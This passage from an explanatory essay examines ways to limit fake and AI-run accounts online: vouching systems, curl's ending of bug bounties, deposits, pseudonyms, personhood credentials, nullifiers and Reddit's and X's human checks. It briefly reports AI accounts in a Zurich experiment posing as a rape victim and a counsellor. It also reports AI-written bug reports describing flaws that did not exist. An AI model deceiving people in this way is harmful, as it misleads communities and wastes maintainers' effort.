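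This works better when honest users' recommendations are hard to get. If r/changemyview had treated each delta as a recommendation, the 13 surviving AI accounts could have had more than ten each. People award deltas, follow accounts and accept friend requests casually, because they lose nothing if they are wrong.

Personal vouching puts a member's reputation at stake along with the newcomer's. Lobsters, a forum for programmers, admits people by invitation and publishes who invited whom. If an account turns out to be fake, moderators can examine the others that came in through the same member.

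Open-source software projects, which let anyone propose changes to their code, began to adopt vouching in 2026. In February, the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto released a tool called Vouch in response to what Willison (2026) described as a deluge of worthless AI-generated contributions. Hashimoto released it because he thought AI had "eliminated the natural barrier to entry" that once let projects trust strangers. In a project that uses Vouch, newcomers can't contribute until a trusted contributor vouches for them. Contributors can also "denounce" somebody, which blocks them. Each project sets its own criteria.

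Projects can also combine their lists, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. This saves good contributors from having to earn trust again in each project, but it also spreads mistakes. If 50 projects accept one another's approvals, and each has an independent 2% chance of approving a particular dishonest applicant, then an applicant who tries them all has a 64% chance of being accepted by the whole group. An unfair denunciation could spread just as easily.

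There seem to be no published figures comparing projects before and after they adopted Vouch. Such a comparison would need to include both any fall in bad contributions and the loss of good ones that newcomers no longer offered.

In January 2026 the arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before journals review them, tightened its long-standing endorsement system. Until then, a university email address was often enough to let a new author submit papers. First-time submitters now need both such an address and co-authorship of a paper someone else has already submitted, or else an endorsement from an established author in the field. An operator can no longer qualify just by getting more email addresses, but the change also excludes capable outsiders who know nobody in the field.

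### What happened when curl stopped paying

The software project curl reduced the gain from abuse instead of increasing the stake. The project makes a very widely used program for transferring data over the internet, and it paid rewards, or bounties, to people who reported security flaws. By 2025 its small security team was receiving many AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, tried several remedies before ending the bounty, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes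 the project as saying that a bounty gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith."

At first the number of reports fell. Stenberg (2026) wrote in February, in *curl security moves again*, that the drop was substantial but might be partly because curl had also moved its reporting to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In March curl went back to its previous service, HackerOne, still without rewards.

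In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the number of reports had risen again, but this time they were good. The volume had doubled, and the share that proved to be real vulnerabilities had returned to about 15% or 16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* summary. Nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance. Stenberg later wrote that worthless reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that the number of good ones was now a harder problem.

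Ending the bounty probably discouraged some people who were only after money, but it can't explain most of the improvement in quality, because dozens of other projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, saw the same trend. Better AI tools are a more likely explanation. A rule against AI-assisted reports would have kept out the useful ones as well.

The figures also show why a deposit would have been hard to use here. Even in the better period, about 85% of reports did not describe real vulnerabilities. If curl had taken a $20 deposit and kept it whenever it couldn't confirm a report, each report would have cost its author $17 on average. Few volunteers would have accepted that. A fair rule would penalise only dishonest or careless reports, and somebody would have to tell those apart from honest mistakes. Stenberg himself wanted the more modest ability to limit how often people could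 report, set a minimum account age, and consider how they had behaved in other projects.

### Who decides, and who gains from a penalty

A stake also gives people a reason to make false accusations. Suppose a platform automatically takes an account's $10 deposit after ten users report the account. An operator whose accounts cost ten cents each could inflict that loss on anyone for a dollar. Making reporters risk their own stake would make false reports more expensive, but people who face harassment might then be afraid to report it.

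The decision to take a deposit is also less trustworthy if whoever makes it keeps the money, as recipients of attention bonds and some platforms do. If users make a million honest posts a day and the platform wrongly penalises 0.5% of them at $10 each, it makes $50,000 a day from its mistakes. Loder and colleagues mention the option of giving the money to a charity or to other participants instead. Whoever decides then no longer profits from mistakes, though a platform could still use penalties to silence its critics.

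### Makridis's case for lasting pseudonyms

Makridis (2026), in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, tries to give users something to lose without making them reveal their names. An outside body would check privately that each user was a distinct person. In public, users would go by a lasting pseudonym and earn non-transferable credentials, such as proof of good standing in a community. A platform could suspend these credentials, and users could appeal.

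In Makridis's model, a user abuses others only if the gain exceeds the expected penalty. Apart from an allowance for delay, this penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by what the user would lose, which is the value of their standing plus the cost of a new identity. This is the condition *pS* > *g* again, where *S* is the total loss. If the chance of getting caught is 5% and abuse is worth 50 cents, that loss must exceed $10 to deter abuse. A new email account costs almost nothing, so nearly all of the loss would have to come from the user's standing. An identity that is hard to replace would help deter even newcomers, who have no standing yet.

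Makridis claims only that this would reduce abuse and fake participation, not political polarisation. That limit is sensible because people who keep the same names can still disagree bitterly. However, the model is theoretical and doesn't estimate how much users value their reputations or how often a platform would catch them misbehaving.

If each person could have only one identity, the researchers in the Zurich experiment couldn't have run 13 accounts without borrowing other people's identities. But the accounts together posted only 10 to 15 times a day, so a single account could have posted all the comments. It would have earned karma too, and its operator might have valued that karma enough to behave. Anyone reading its history, though, would have noticed if it claimed to be a rape victim one day and a trauma counsellor the next. A lasting pseudonym would have made the invented identities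 harder to sustain, but it wouldn't have shown that AI was writing the comments.

The scheme is weaker if people will lend or sell their identities. Someone else can use a credential with its owner's help even if it can't be moved to another account, and Makridis acknowledges that people might rent theirs out. If renting one cost $20, that would be the model's cost of a new identity. With a 5% chance of getting caught, a $20 loss would deter abuse worth up to $1 a post, but not the political operator's replies, which are worth $10 each.

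Mistaken penalties also do more harm when people can't start again with a new identity. If 0.5% of honest posts were wrongly penalised, the error rate used earlier, someone who posted ten times a day would have about a 95% chance of at least one wrongful penalty within two months. A platform that took away a lasting identity after one offence would soon lose most of its active members. Makridis therefore wants platforms to start with warnings and temporary limits, give reasons, allow appeals and offer a way back. He also wants most penalties to apply only within one community, which protects people from a blacklist but lets an abuser start again in another community.

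## Proving that there is one person behind an account

Caps, deposits and bans all work better when an operator who loses an account can't open another. To prevent this, Friedman and Resnick proposed giving each person a single identifier that didn't reveal their name. The modern version is the personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is a distinct person that doesn't reveal who they are.

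*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements. The first is uniqueness, which means that the issuer must aim to give each person only one credential. The issuer must also limit the harm when people lose or transfer theirs. The second is unlinkability, which means that people can use their credentials without anyone tracing that use. Each service sees a different pseudonym, and the services can't connect these pseudonyms even if they pool their records with the issuer's.

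The idea relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break advanced cryptography. Adler and colleagues thought AI could do neither in 2024. Whether AI can break the cryptography depends on which algorithms a system uses, so an issuer has to be able to replace them.

### Four claims about people

A site that advertises "real people" might be claiming that a person is present now, that a person is responsible for the account, that this person has no second account, or that a person wrote a particular post. A credential supports only some of these claims, and so do two more familiar checks, passkeys and liveness checks. A passkey replaces a password with a secret key on a phone or computer, which the owner usually unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. A liveness check tests whether a living person is there at that moment, for example by asking them to turn their head on camera.

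| Claim | Personhood credential | Passkey | Liveness check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person is present now | Not by itself | Weakly, if someone has to unlock the device | Yes, unless software fools it |
| A person is responsible for the account | Partly | No | No |
| This person has no second account | Yes, within the issuer's limits | No | No |
| A person wrote this post | No | No | No |

Passkeys and video checks don't show that each account belongs to a different person, because one person can create any number of passkeys and can turn their head on camera for 50 accounts in an afternoon. Adler and colleagues make the same objection to phone numbers, email addresses and hardware security keys, which are not scarce enough to show that two users are different people. They also warn that AI can fake a selfie of someone holding an identity card.

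A credential only partly supports the claim that someone can be held responsible for what an account does. A service can suspend the holder and refuse to let them back in, but somebody the account has harmed can't use the credential to find out whom to sue.

A site can combine these checks, for instance by requiring a credential at sign-up and occasional liveness checks. A liveness check shows that somebody is there, but not that it is the person who enrolled, unless the site compares the face with one on record, at some loss of privacy to the user. No combination shows who wrote a post, because a person can pass every check and then paste in text from a chatbot.

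### How a service notices a second account

Suppose Ana wants a credential from an issuer that relies on identity cards. She shows her card to enrol, and the issuer records the card's number so that she can't enrol with it again.

Ana's phone then generates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key stays on the phone, and the issuer adds the public key to its list of valid credentials. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. The issuer doesn't need to record which public key belongs to which card. It also has to avoid revealing the connection by accident, which could happen, for example, if it marked each key with the time it was issued.

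When Ana joins a forum, her phone has to show that she is on the list without showing which entry is hers. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In a simple example, Ana has two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green, and she wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and Ana tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers her friend is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

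Ana's phone does something similar with mathematics. It proves to the forum that she knows the private key for some public key on the list. Such proofs are now fairly quick. Porcelli (2026) reports in *Clear Human Web* that one scheme can prove possession of a digital identity document on a phone in under a second.

The forum must also check whether Ana already has an account. Her phone combines her private key with the forum's name and runs the result through a hash function. The output might be 4821 for the forum and 9067 for a marketplace. Ana gets 4821 every time she signs up to the forum, so the forum can tell if she tries to open a second account or return after a ban. The zero-knowledge proof also shows that the number was calculated correctly, so she can't make up a different one.

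The forum and the marketplace can't tell that 4821 and 9067 belong to the same person. The issuer can't either, because it doesn't know Ana's private key. Cryptographers call each of these numbers a nullifier. World ID, a credential based on iris scans, derives the nullifier from the user, the service and the particular action, so a service can limit sign-ups and votes separately. A service could also allow each person three accounts without being able to link them.

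Unlinkability applies only to the credential itself. Sites may still recognise Ana by her browser or network address, or by what she writes.

Losing a phone is a harder problem. If the issuer never recorded which public key was Ana's, it doesn't know which key to cancel, and giving her a new credential would leave her with two. Adler and colleagues suggest making credentials expire quickly, so that she only has to wait for the old one to expire before getting another. But if the new credential has a new private key, all her pseudonyms change, and a forum that had banned her would no longer recognise her. To make bans last, the issuer has to carry something over from the old credential, which is harder to do privately. In April 2026, World, the company behind World ID, switched from credentials tied to one device to accounts that users can recover, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships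 World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*.

### Giving a credential a quota

A forum can limit each person to ten posts a day by counting the posts made under each pseudonym. But this lets the forum link each person's posts, and some messaging networks have no central server to do the counting. A rate-limiting nullifier avoids both problems. Members post anonymously, but anyone who exceeds the limit reveals their own secret key.

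The method relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a line. In Vac's *32/RLN-V1*, a draft specification, each member has a secret number *a*₀. The member's software calculates a second number, *a*₁, from *a*₀, the period and the name of the application. It also uses a hash function to turn each message into a number *x*, and must attach *y* = *a*₀ + *a*₁*x* to the message.

Suppose Ana's secret is 7, her *a*₁ for today is 3, and the limit is one message a day.

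| Message | *x* | *y* = 7 + 3*x* |
|---|---|---|
| First today | 2 | 13 |
| Second today | 5 | 22 |

After the first message, everyone knows that Ana's line passes through the point (2, 13). This doesn't give away her secret, which could be 7 with a slope of 3, 1 with a slope of 6, or 9 with a slope of 2. In practice, the numbers are far too large to guess. If she sends the second message, anyone can calculate that the slope is (22 − 13)/(5 − 2) = 3 and that her secret is 13 − 3 × 2 = 7.

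If Ana waits until tomorrow, she gets a new slope, say 4. A message with *x* = 6 then gives *y* = 31. A line through this point and today's first point would give a secret of 4, which is wrong.

Each message also carries a zero-knowledge proof that the sender is on the membership list and has calculated *y* correctly. A fingerprint derived from *a*₁ shows whether two messages came from the same member in the same period. The fingerprint changes each period, so it doesn't link a member's messages from different periods.

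Anyone who recovers a member's secret can have that member removed, and the member may lose a deposit. The original proposal, *Semaphore RLN, rate limiting nullifier*, gave a third of the deposit to whoever exposed the member and destroyed the rest. An accuser can't frame someone who has kept to the limit without knowing that person's secret. This system is much better than deposits that depend on user reports, but it works only for violations that software can count.

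Larger quotas are also possible. *Collaborative Rate Limiting Nullifier Signaling* (Gürel, Şen and Yayla, 2026) describes the general form, in which each member may send up to *r* messages per period. For a limit of ten, the software can give each member ten numbered slots a day, each with its own line, so a member reveals the secret only by using the same slot twice.

The penalty is harsh for an honest user whose phone and laptop happen to use the same slot. A forum with a central server could reject the extra message instead. Vac also warns that the technology is experimental and unaudited.

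Like other caps, the quota applies to each entry on the membership list, so an operator with 500 entries has 500 quotas. Under Vac's draft, applications are expected to require money or a reputable social media account for each entry. With a personhood credential, they would instead check that each entry belongs to a different person.

### Four ways to tell people apart

The cryptography can't establish uniqueness. It can only preserve whatever the issuer established at enrolment, for which there are four main methods.

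| Method | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Iris scan | Everyone's irises are distinguishable, and the scanners are honest | A false match turns away a new person, or a compromised scanner admits invented ones |
| Government document | The state gives each person one, and the issuer can recognise a genuine one | Some people have two, others have none, and some documents are forged |
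| Social vouching | Members know the people they vouch for and whether those people have already joined | One person joins through several groups of friends |
| In-person gathering | Nobody can be in two places at once | Some people can't attend, and organisers may add false names |

World is the best-known company to use iris scans. Its device, the Orb, turns a scan into a 12,800-digit code, and the person receives cryptocurrency as a reward (Annett, Keagle and Giordano, *The Orb's Eye*). The system compares the code with those of everyone already enrolled and rejects the newcomer if it finds a match (Yellow, *What Comes After Passwords?*, 2026).

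This comparison must be more accurate as more people enroll. By World's own count, about 18 million people have enrolled. For World to wrongly reject fewer than one newcomer in 1,000, the chance that two different people's codes match must be below about one in 18 billion. World chose irises because it considered them the most accurate way to check uniqueness worldwide, according to World DAO's *World ID implementing PoP at scale*.

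World ID now also has a Selfie Check for less sensitive uses. UC Today's *What If You Weren’t Actually There?* describes it as easier for users. A selfie may be much weaker evidence of uniqueness than an iris scan, so a site that accepts World ID should find out which check a user passed.

Outsiders also have to trust the scanner. Adler and colleagues note that it is hard to confirm that a company's own hardware has no backdoor. World has published the Orb's design, which helps but doesn't prove that every device follows it.

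Government documents don't require new scanners, and many passports contain a chip whose digital signature an issuer can check. World objects that more than half of the world's people have no digitally verifiable document, according to Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*. Documents are also unique only within one country, so someone with two nationalities may get two credentials.

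Social vouching is better at showing that a person exists than that they have only one credential. A man's colleagues and his chess club can both honestly vouch for him without knowing that the other has. Adler and colleagues suggest adding another check, such as biometrics, though people may have chosen vouching to avoid such checks.

Gatherings solve this problem by having everyone enrol at the same moment, which was one of Douceur's conditions for preventing Sybil attacks. Idena, a cryptocurrency project, tried this online by having all members take a test at the same time. Porcelli reports that many members let "puppeteers" use their keys, sometimes for payment, and that 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts by May 2022. The tests may well have shown that a different person took the test for each account, but they couldn't show that these people acted independently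 afterwards.

Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to one, so that people can choose a method they trust and no issuer has too much power. This weakens the limit somewhat. If a forum accepts three issuers, each person can open three accounts. An operator who wants 500 accounts then needs the help of 167 people instead of 500, which is still much harder than getting 500 email addresses.

### Repeating the check

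Idena's experience suggests checking more than once whether a member still controls an account. The Human Challenge Oracle, described earlier, uses repeated short puzzles, which AI models mostly failed in its first test.

That result did not last. In a later version of the work, *Sustained Participation as a Security Resource* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 97% to 100% of image-matching puzzles. People were right 85% to 95% of the time in published studies of comparable tasks, so such a test would turn away honest people more often than software.

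Maleki and colleagues therefore no longer claim that whoever solves the puzzles is human. They now argue that any person or program can answer only so many puzzles through one connection before time runs out. In their example, a connection can handle 12 accounts per period, so 1,000 accounts need 84 connections at once. This makes the design more author-neutral, because it no longer depends on whether a person or a program answers.

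But the number of connections matters less than their cost. If an AI model cost a fifth of a cent per answer, an operator would pay $2 a day to keep 1,000 accounts active with one puzzle each, compared with $50 for the hired workers in the earlier example. Maleki and colleagues accept that their theorem puts a price on accounts only if each connection has some minimum cost.

They also suggest a daily login tied to a particular device. An operator would then need 1,000 phones for 1,000 accounts, which would be expensive, but the same phones would work every day. Repeating the uniqueness check seems more useful. If a credential's owner had to renew it in person every month, anyone who had borrowed it would need the owner's help each time.

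### Vouching for software

Many people will want AI agents to use websites for them. A rule that admits only humans would exclude these agents, but a rule based on credentials can admit them if a person vouches for each one.

Porcelli's proposal builds on Privacy Pass, an internet standard that Apple and Cloudflare already use to let some visitors skip CAPTCHAs. An issuer signs tokens without seeing them, much as Friedman and Resnick's intermediary signed through carbon paper. A site can check the signature but can't find out who received the token. These tokens currently show that a device is genuine or that the visitor has solved a challenge, but they don't show that a person is there.

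In the Clear Human Web, tokens would show that a person vouches for the visitor to a site. The European Union requires its member states to offer residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. A person's wallet would show their identity data to one registered issuer, which would sign a fixed number of tokens for a set period, such as a month. Their browser would then spend one token at the start of each session on a participating site. If the person let an AI agent browse for them, the agent would spend tokens from the same supply, and the site couldn't tell whether the person or the agent was browsing.

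Anyone who publishes a participating site would also need a badge showing that a person with an identity document vouches for the site. The badge would not show that a person wrote the pages or that their contents are true.

The limit on tokens has two weaknesses. If the issuer allowed 300 tokens a month, one person could appear on a single site as 300 different visitors. The current design for EU wallets also lets users delete the pseudonym they use with an issuer and create another, so one person could collect 300 more. Porcelli acknowledges that the limit will hold for each person only when wallets allow only one pseudonym per issuer.

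The tokens are also better suited to reading than to posting or voting. Because a site can't connect two visits by the same person, it can't ban anybody for longer than a session. For comments and votes, Porcelli would use a pseudonym for each site, like Ana's, but wallets don't yet support that.

Adler and colleagues propose something similar for agents that trade or negotiate. An agent would show that it acts for a credential holder, and a marketplace could suspend the holder's right to use agents if one of them cheated. A seller could also learn that five agents making low offers all act for the same buyer, without learning who the buyer is. UC Today reported in April 2026 that Okta, which makes login software, was building a product to identify the person behind an agent's actions. Together with World ID, it would let services set limits for each verified human instead of each agent.

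### Borrowed credentials and AI-written posts

A forum might require a credential from every member and still be full of posts written by AI. Members can let an AI post for them or lend their credentials to somebody else. Porcelli points out that a site can't distinguish a rented credential from one that a person has given to their own software. The forum can therefore guarantee that each account has a different credential, but not that its members are talking to people.

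Adler and colleagues accept this but argue that limiting the number of accounts is enough to greatly reduce deception. Someone could let an AI run their one verified dating profile to defraud people, but they would have less success than with many profiles. A false post is also less likely to spread if its author has no other accounts to promote it.

The reply is convincing where the harm comes from one operator posing as many people. If each person can have only one account, an operator who wants 500 votes has to persuade 500 people to lend their credentials, and any of them might reveal the scheme. The reply is less convincing where a single account can do a lot of harm. A human swindler can keep up a limited number of romances, but an AI could carry on 1,000 conversations from a single profile. The dating site would need to limit how many strangers each person can message, as well as how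 many accounts they can have.

The effect of the limit on accounts also depends on the price of a borrowed credential. Porcelli cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents hire people for small jobs, including credential fraud, at a median of $25. At that price, 500 accounts would cost $12,500, compared with $50 at ten cents each. The higher cost would probably deter an advertiser but might not deter a government.

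Adler and colleagues expect people to be reluctant to part with their only credential. That makes sense for a service they use, because a borrower could get them banned from it. But most people don't belong to most forums. If ten million people in a country hold credentials and a political forum has 20,000 members, nearly all credential holders could lend their place on that forum without giving up anything they use. Lending would be riskier if it exposed the owner's secret key, because the borrower could then use the credential everywhere.

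Some sites will still want to forbid AI-written posts or conversations altogether. Adler and colleagues suggest that such a site look for signs of automation, such as an account that is active at all hours. The site would then rely on detection again, and could wrongly ban an honest member who writes a lot or sleeps badly.

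## How human checks have worked on platforms

In 2026, Reddit and X began asking some users to prove they were human. Both companies check only accounts that behave like software, so they still have to detect those accounts first.

### Reddit's labels and checks

Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, announced Reddit's policy on bots on 25 March 2026 ("Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)"). Permitted bots, such as programs that help moderators run their communities, carry an "App" label. On 31 March the label moved from what the bot posted to the account's profile, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Reddit asked developers to register their bots and to use separate accounts for automation and personal use. Otherwise, a moderator who runs a script for routine jobs from a personal account could be labelled as a bot despite writing every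 comment by hand. Huffman acknowledged this grey area, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026).

The labels identify accounts that their operators have registered as bots. An operator using 500 accounts to pose as 500 people has no reason to register any of them, so Reddit relies on removal and the new checks for such accounts.

If an unlabelled account looks automated, Reddit may ask for confirmation that a person is behind it, and may restrict the account if it gets none. Huffman said this would be rare. The first checks use passkeys and Face ID, which work on the user's own device, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Huffman wrote that a passkey shows "a human probably did something" but doesn't prove individuality, so it can't reveal that one person is behind 500 accounts.

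Reddit was also considering World ID, which could reveal that. Huffman said the internet needs services like this, which keep a person's identity separate from their account. He ranked government documents last for both security and privacy, and said Reddit would use them only where the law requires them, as in the United Kingdom and Australia.

Reddit isn't trying to stop people from posting AI-written text, which Huffman called "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)." He left each community to set its own rules on it. The policy therefore concerns whether a person is responsible for an account, and for now it does little to limit how many accounts that person has.

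Many users welcomed the labels but disliked the checks. One told Reddit that Instagram had wrongly flagged her as a bot and not restored her account even after she sent videos of herself. PPC Land also described a fear of malicious reports. Reddit planned to treat users' complaints about suspected bots, including informal comments, as evidence, so people could try to get checks imposed on those whose views they disliked. Slashdot's *Reddit Is Weighing Identity Verification Methods To Combat Its Bot Problem* quotes Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian, who agreed that something had to be done but said he didn't "know how to sell face-scanning to Redditors or even lurkers".

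### What Reddit has reported since

On 30 April, an investment analyst asked Huffman how well verification and labelling were going. According to Reddit's transcript (2026), he replied that the company had released a few things and had more on the way, but he gave no figures. He also said that passkeys make logging in easier, which should lead more people to use Reddit with an account. Reddit therefore has a commercial reason to promote passkeys even if they stop few AI accounts.

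In July, Huffman told investors that Reddit was "the most human place on the internet". The prepared remarks in the transcript (Reddit, 2026) don't mention the human checks.

On 29 October, Huffman announced a much broader measure that would make Reddit a "primarily logged-in experience" and limit what people without an account can see (McKay, *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon*, 2026). His reasons included personalisation, unauthorised scraping and automated traffic, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026). Requiring a login lets a site limit how much each account can read, as X did in 2023, but it doesn't show that anyone is human, and it burdens every casual visitor.

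Outsiders will find it difficult to tell how many visitors this drives away. Reddit had already decided to stop reporting logged-in and logged-out users separately after the second quarter of 2026. Its later totals may show a fall in visitors, but not how many people who used to read without an account have opened one.

### X's liveness checks

X introduced its own checks in October 2026. The company says it may check an account if its systems flag it for "unusual or automated-looking activity", according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). The check asks the user for a selfie video or for Face ID or Touch ID, Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X adds liveness check to counter bots*. X also planned to let people wave a hand in front of the camera, which would be less intrusive.

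If users verify with a video, X could in principle detect the same face on several accounts. But users can choose Touch ID instead, which doesn't show X their face, so one person can still pass the check for many accounts.

X does not appear to have published how many accounts it has checked, how many passed or whether spam has fallen since. Hutchinson noted that reports suggest X's bot problem has got worse since Elon Musk bought the company, but they can't show the effect of the check introduced in October 2026.

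### Accounts that raise no suspicion

Checks triggered by suspicion never reach an AI account that looks normal. The imaginary platform described earlier had 950,000 human accounts and 50,000 run by AI. The weaker of its two detectors flagged 60% of the AI accounts and 5% of the human ones. The table compares three policies, assuming one person in ten fails or refuses a check.

| | Ban flagged accounts | Check flagged accounts | Check everyone |
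|---|---|---|---|
| AI accounts that face a ban or check | 30,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| AI accounts that face neither | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| People who have to take a check | 0 | 47,500 | 950,000 |
| People the platform loses | 47,500 | 4,750 | 95,000 |

Checking flagged accounts harms honest users far less than banning them, because most can pass the check in seconds. A platform could therefore flag accounts on weaker evidence and check more of the AI ones. But if the detector still flags the same accounts, 20,000 AI accounts will never be checked, however good the check is.

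An AI account that faces a check may still pass it, because the operator can have a person take it. At $12 an hour, 500 checks of 30 seconds each would cost $50. During the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit, the platform hid the posts of 21 of the team's 34 accounts. If it had sent those accounts a passkey or liveness check instead, the researchers could have passed it themselves and kept all 21. The other 13 accounts would probably never have faced a check.

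A platform could instead check accounts at random. If every account had a 2% chance of a check each month, a person with one account would be checked about once every four years, while an operator with 500 accounts would face ten checks a month. Liveness checks would cost the operator only about $1 a month. With uniqueness checks, which test whether each account belongs to a different person, the operator could pass for only one account and would lose the others as they were checked, but 78% of accounts would go unchecked in the first year.

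### Spaces that check every member

Dating apps have gone furthest towards checking everyone. In several countries and some US states, Tinder requires new members to complete Face Check, which uses a video selfie to check that a live person is present and matches the profile photos. Tinder also keeps an encrypted map of the face so that it can detect the same face on several Tinder accounts.

Match Group, which owns Tinder, reported in October 2025 that where Face Check was in use, members' exposure to "bad actors" had fallen by 60% and reports of them by 40%. These are among the few published figures on what happened after a platform began checking all newcomers, but they come from the company itself, and other safety measures may have contributed. Reports may also have fallen partly because Tinder had fewer members to make them, though a 10% drop in membership would explain only about a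 quarter of the decline. Match did not say in that announcement how many people gave up when asked for a selfie.

Tinder's experience may not transfer to a forum like Reddit. People on a dating app already show their faces and hope to meet one another, so a selfie check reveals little more than their profile does. Many people use Reddit because they can be anonymous. PPC Land described several users who said they would leave if Reddit made identity checks compulsory, though people who say they will leave don't always do so.

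Smaller communities have run checks of their own. In 2019, r/BlackPeopleTwitter, a Reddit community about Black people's posts on Twitter, began limiting its most contentious discussions to members its moderators had approved. Black members could qualify by sending a photo of their forearm with their username. People could still read every discussion, and join the unrestricted ones, without being checked. But photos are weaker evidence now that AI can produce them, and volunteers have to look at every one.

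Even in a small group, checks can put off genuine newcomers, as they did among the parents of premature babies described earlier. But members of a small group can at least talk to the people they doubt, which isn't practical on a platform with millions of members.

### How far World ID reaches

World ID would let a large platform check that each account belongs to a different person without collecting faces itself, but few people have one. World says it has enrolled 18 million people, about 0.2% of the world's population. Even if all of them used Reddit every day, they would make up no more than 14% of its more than 130 million daily users, so Reddit could hardly require a World ID.

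Partners give people more reasons to enrol in World ID. In 2025, World and Match Group announced a trial of it on Tinder in Japan. The version released in April 2026 came with integrations for the video-call service Zoom and the electronic-signature service DocuSign. Okta's planned product for AI agents would also use World ID. But an integration only makes World ID available, so the number of partners doesn't show how many customers use it.

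World grows slowly because its iris scan has to happen in person. When it launched in the United States in May 2025, it opened in just six cities. If 1,000 scanners each enrolled 200 people a day, they would need 650 days to enrol as many people as use Reddit daily, and people far from a scanner would still have to travel. The selfie version avoids this problem but is probably a weaker check.

World's total also includes some people who enrolled for the cryptocurrency reward and may never use the credential to log in anywhere. The number of people who use it each month, broken down by service, would be more useful.

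### What a borrowed identity costs

According to news reports in May 2023, World IDs sold for $30 or less on the Chinese black market. Porcelli cited a similar median price, $25, for small jobs that included credential fraud. At $30 each, the Zurich team would have paid $630 for credentials to replace the 21 accounts that Reddit hid.

These are advertised prices, which don't show how many credentials were sold or how many worked. World has since added a face check that compares the person holding the phone with a picture taken at enrolment. If a service asked for this check regularly, a borrowed credential would be harder to use, because its owner would have to help each time.

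The best evidence of how common borrowed credentials are comes from Idena, where a few entities came to control a large share of the accounts. Idena paid people for taking part, which made their accounts worth controlling. Borrowing might be much rarer on a forum that doesn't pay its members, but there seem to be no published counts for social networks.

### What removal counts leave out

When Reddit announced the checks, it said it removes about 100,000 accounts a day. PPC Land later updated its article to clarify that this was a long-standing rate and not an increase, so the figure does not measure the effect of the new policy.

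The number of fake accounts Reddit removes would tell us little about how many remain. If Reddit removed 100,000 a day, 10,000 would survive if operators opened 110,000, and 400,000 would survive if they opened 500,000. A rise in removals could mean that detection has improved or that more fake accounts are arriving, and a fall could mean that operators have given up or have learned to avoid detection. Where accounts cost ten cents each, a single operator could add 100,000 to the removal count for $10,000.

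The number of fake accounts a platform removes can be very different from the number that remain. Facebook removed 2.2 billion fake accounts in the first three months of 2019, almost as many as it had monthly users, after removing 1.2 billion in the previous three months. It attributed the increase to automated attempts to create accounts in bulk, most of which it stopped within minutes. Facebook also estimated that about 5% of its monthly active accounts were fake, which, unlike the removal count, gives some idea of how likely users were to encounter fake accounts.

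In June 2026, Huffman reported that Reddit was blocking up to 23 million views of spam a day and cancelling nearly two million inauthentic votes, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* (2026). Views and votes are better measures of harm than accounts, because an account that nobody sees does little damage and a vote can change what thousands of people read. But these figures cover only what Reddit caught. Whether two million cancelled votes is reassuring or alarming depends on how many false votes remained, which could be 20,000 or ten million.

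### How a platform could measure its checks

A platform could learn much more by randomly choosing half of a large set of similar communities, introducing a check in those, and comparing them with the rest. In each half, investigators would examine a random sample of active accounts, including those that had raised no suspicion, without knowing which communities used the check. Samples of 2,000 accounts from each half would usually be enough to detect a fall in fake accounts from 5% to 3%. The investigators' mistakes would matter less if they were equally common in both halves. The platform should also compare the share of views and votes that came from fake accounts, and how many established members stopped posting.

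The platform could find out what share of AI accounts escape suspicion by running some itself, with the agreement of the communities where they post. If it ran 200 and its systems sent checks to only 80, it would know that 60% of accounts like these escape.

Platforms can overestimate how many bots their checks stop, because some people ignore such requests or stop using a site that makes them. Suppose a platform sends checks to 10,000 flagged accounts, of which 6,000 pass, and restricts the 4,000 that fail or don't respond. It could estimate how many of the 4,000 belong to people by sending the same request to members it already knows to be people. If 20% of those members failed or ignored it, and no AI account ever passed, then the flagged accounts would have included 7,500 people and 2,500 bots, and 1,500 of the restricted accounts would have belonged to people.

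## Delays and prompts applied to everyone

Friction is a delay, prompt or extra step that a platform adds to an action for every user, such as a box that suggests reading an article before sharing it. The checks that Reddit and X introduced, by contrast, interrupt only accounts that look suspicious. Like a cap on posts, friction doesn't require users to reveal anything about themselves.

Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026), in *The case against efficiency*, compare friction to speed humps, which one study linked to 53% to 60% lower odds that a car would injure or kill a child. The comparison fits many prompts less well, because a speed hump slows every car, while these prompts, like road signs, affect only people who pay attention to them.

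### Making people think and making them wait

Delays and prompts can make people reflect before they act, and they make each action take longer, but neither effect makes much difference to an AI account.

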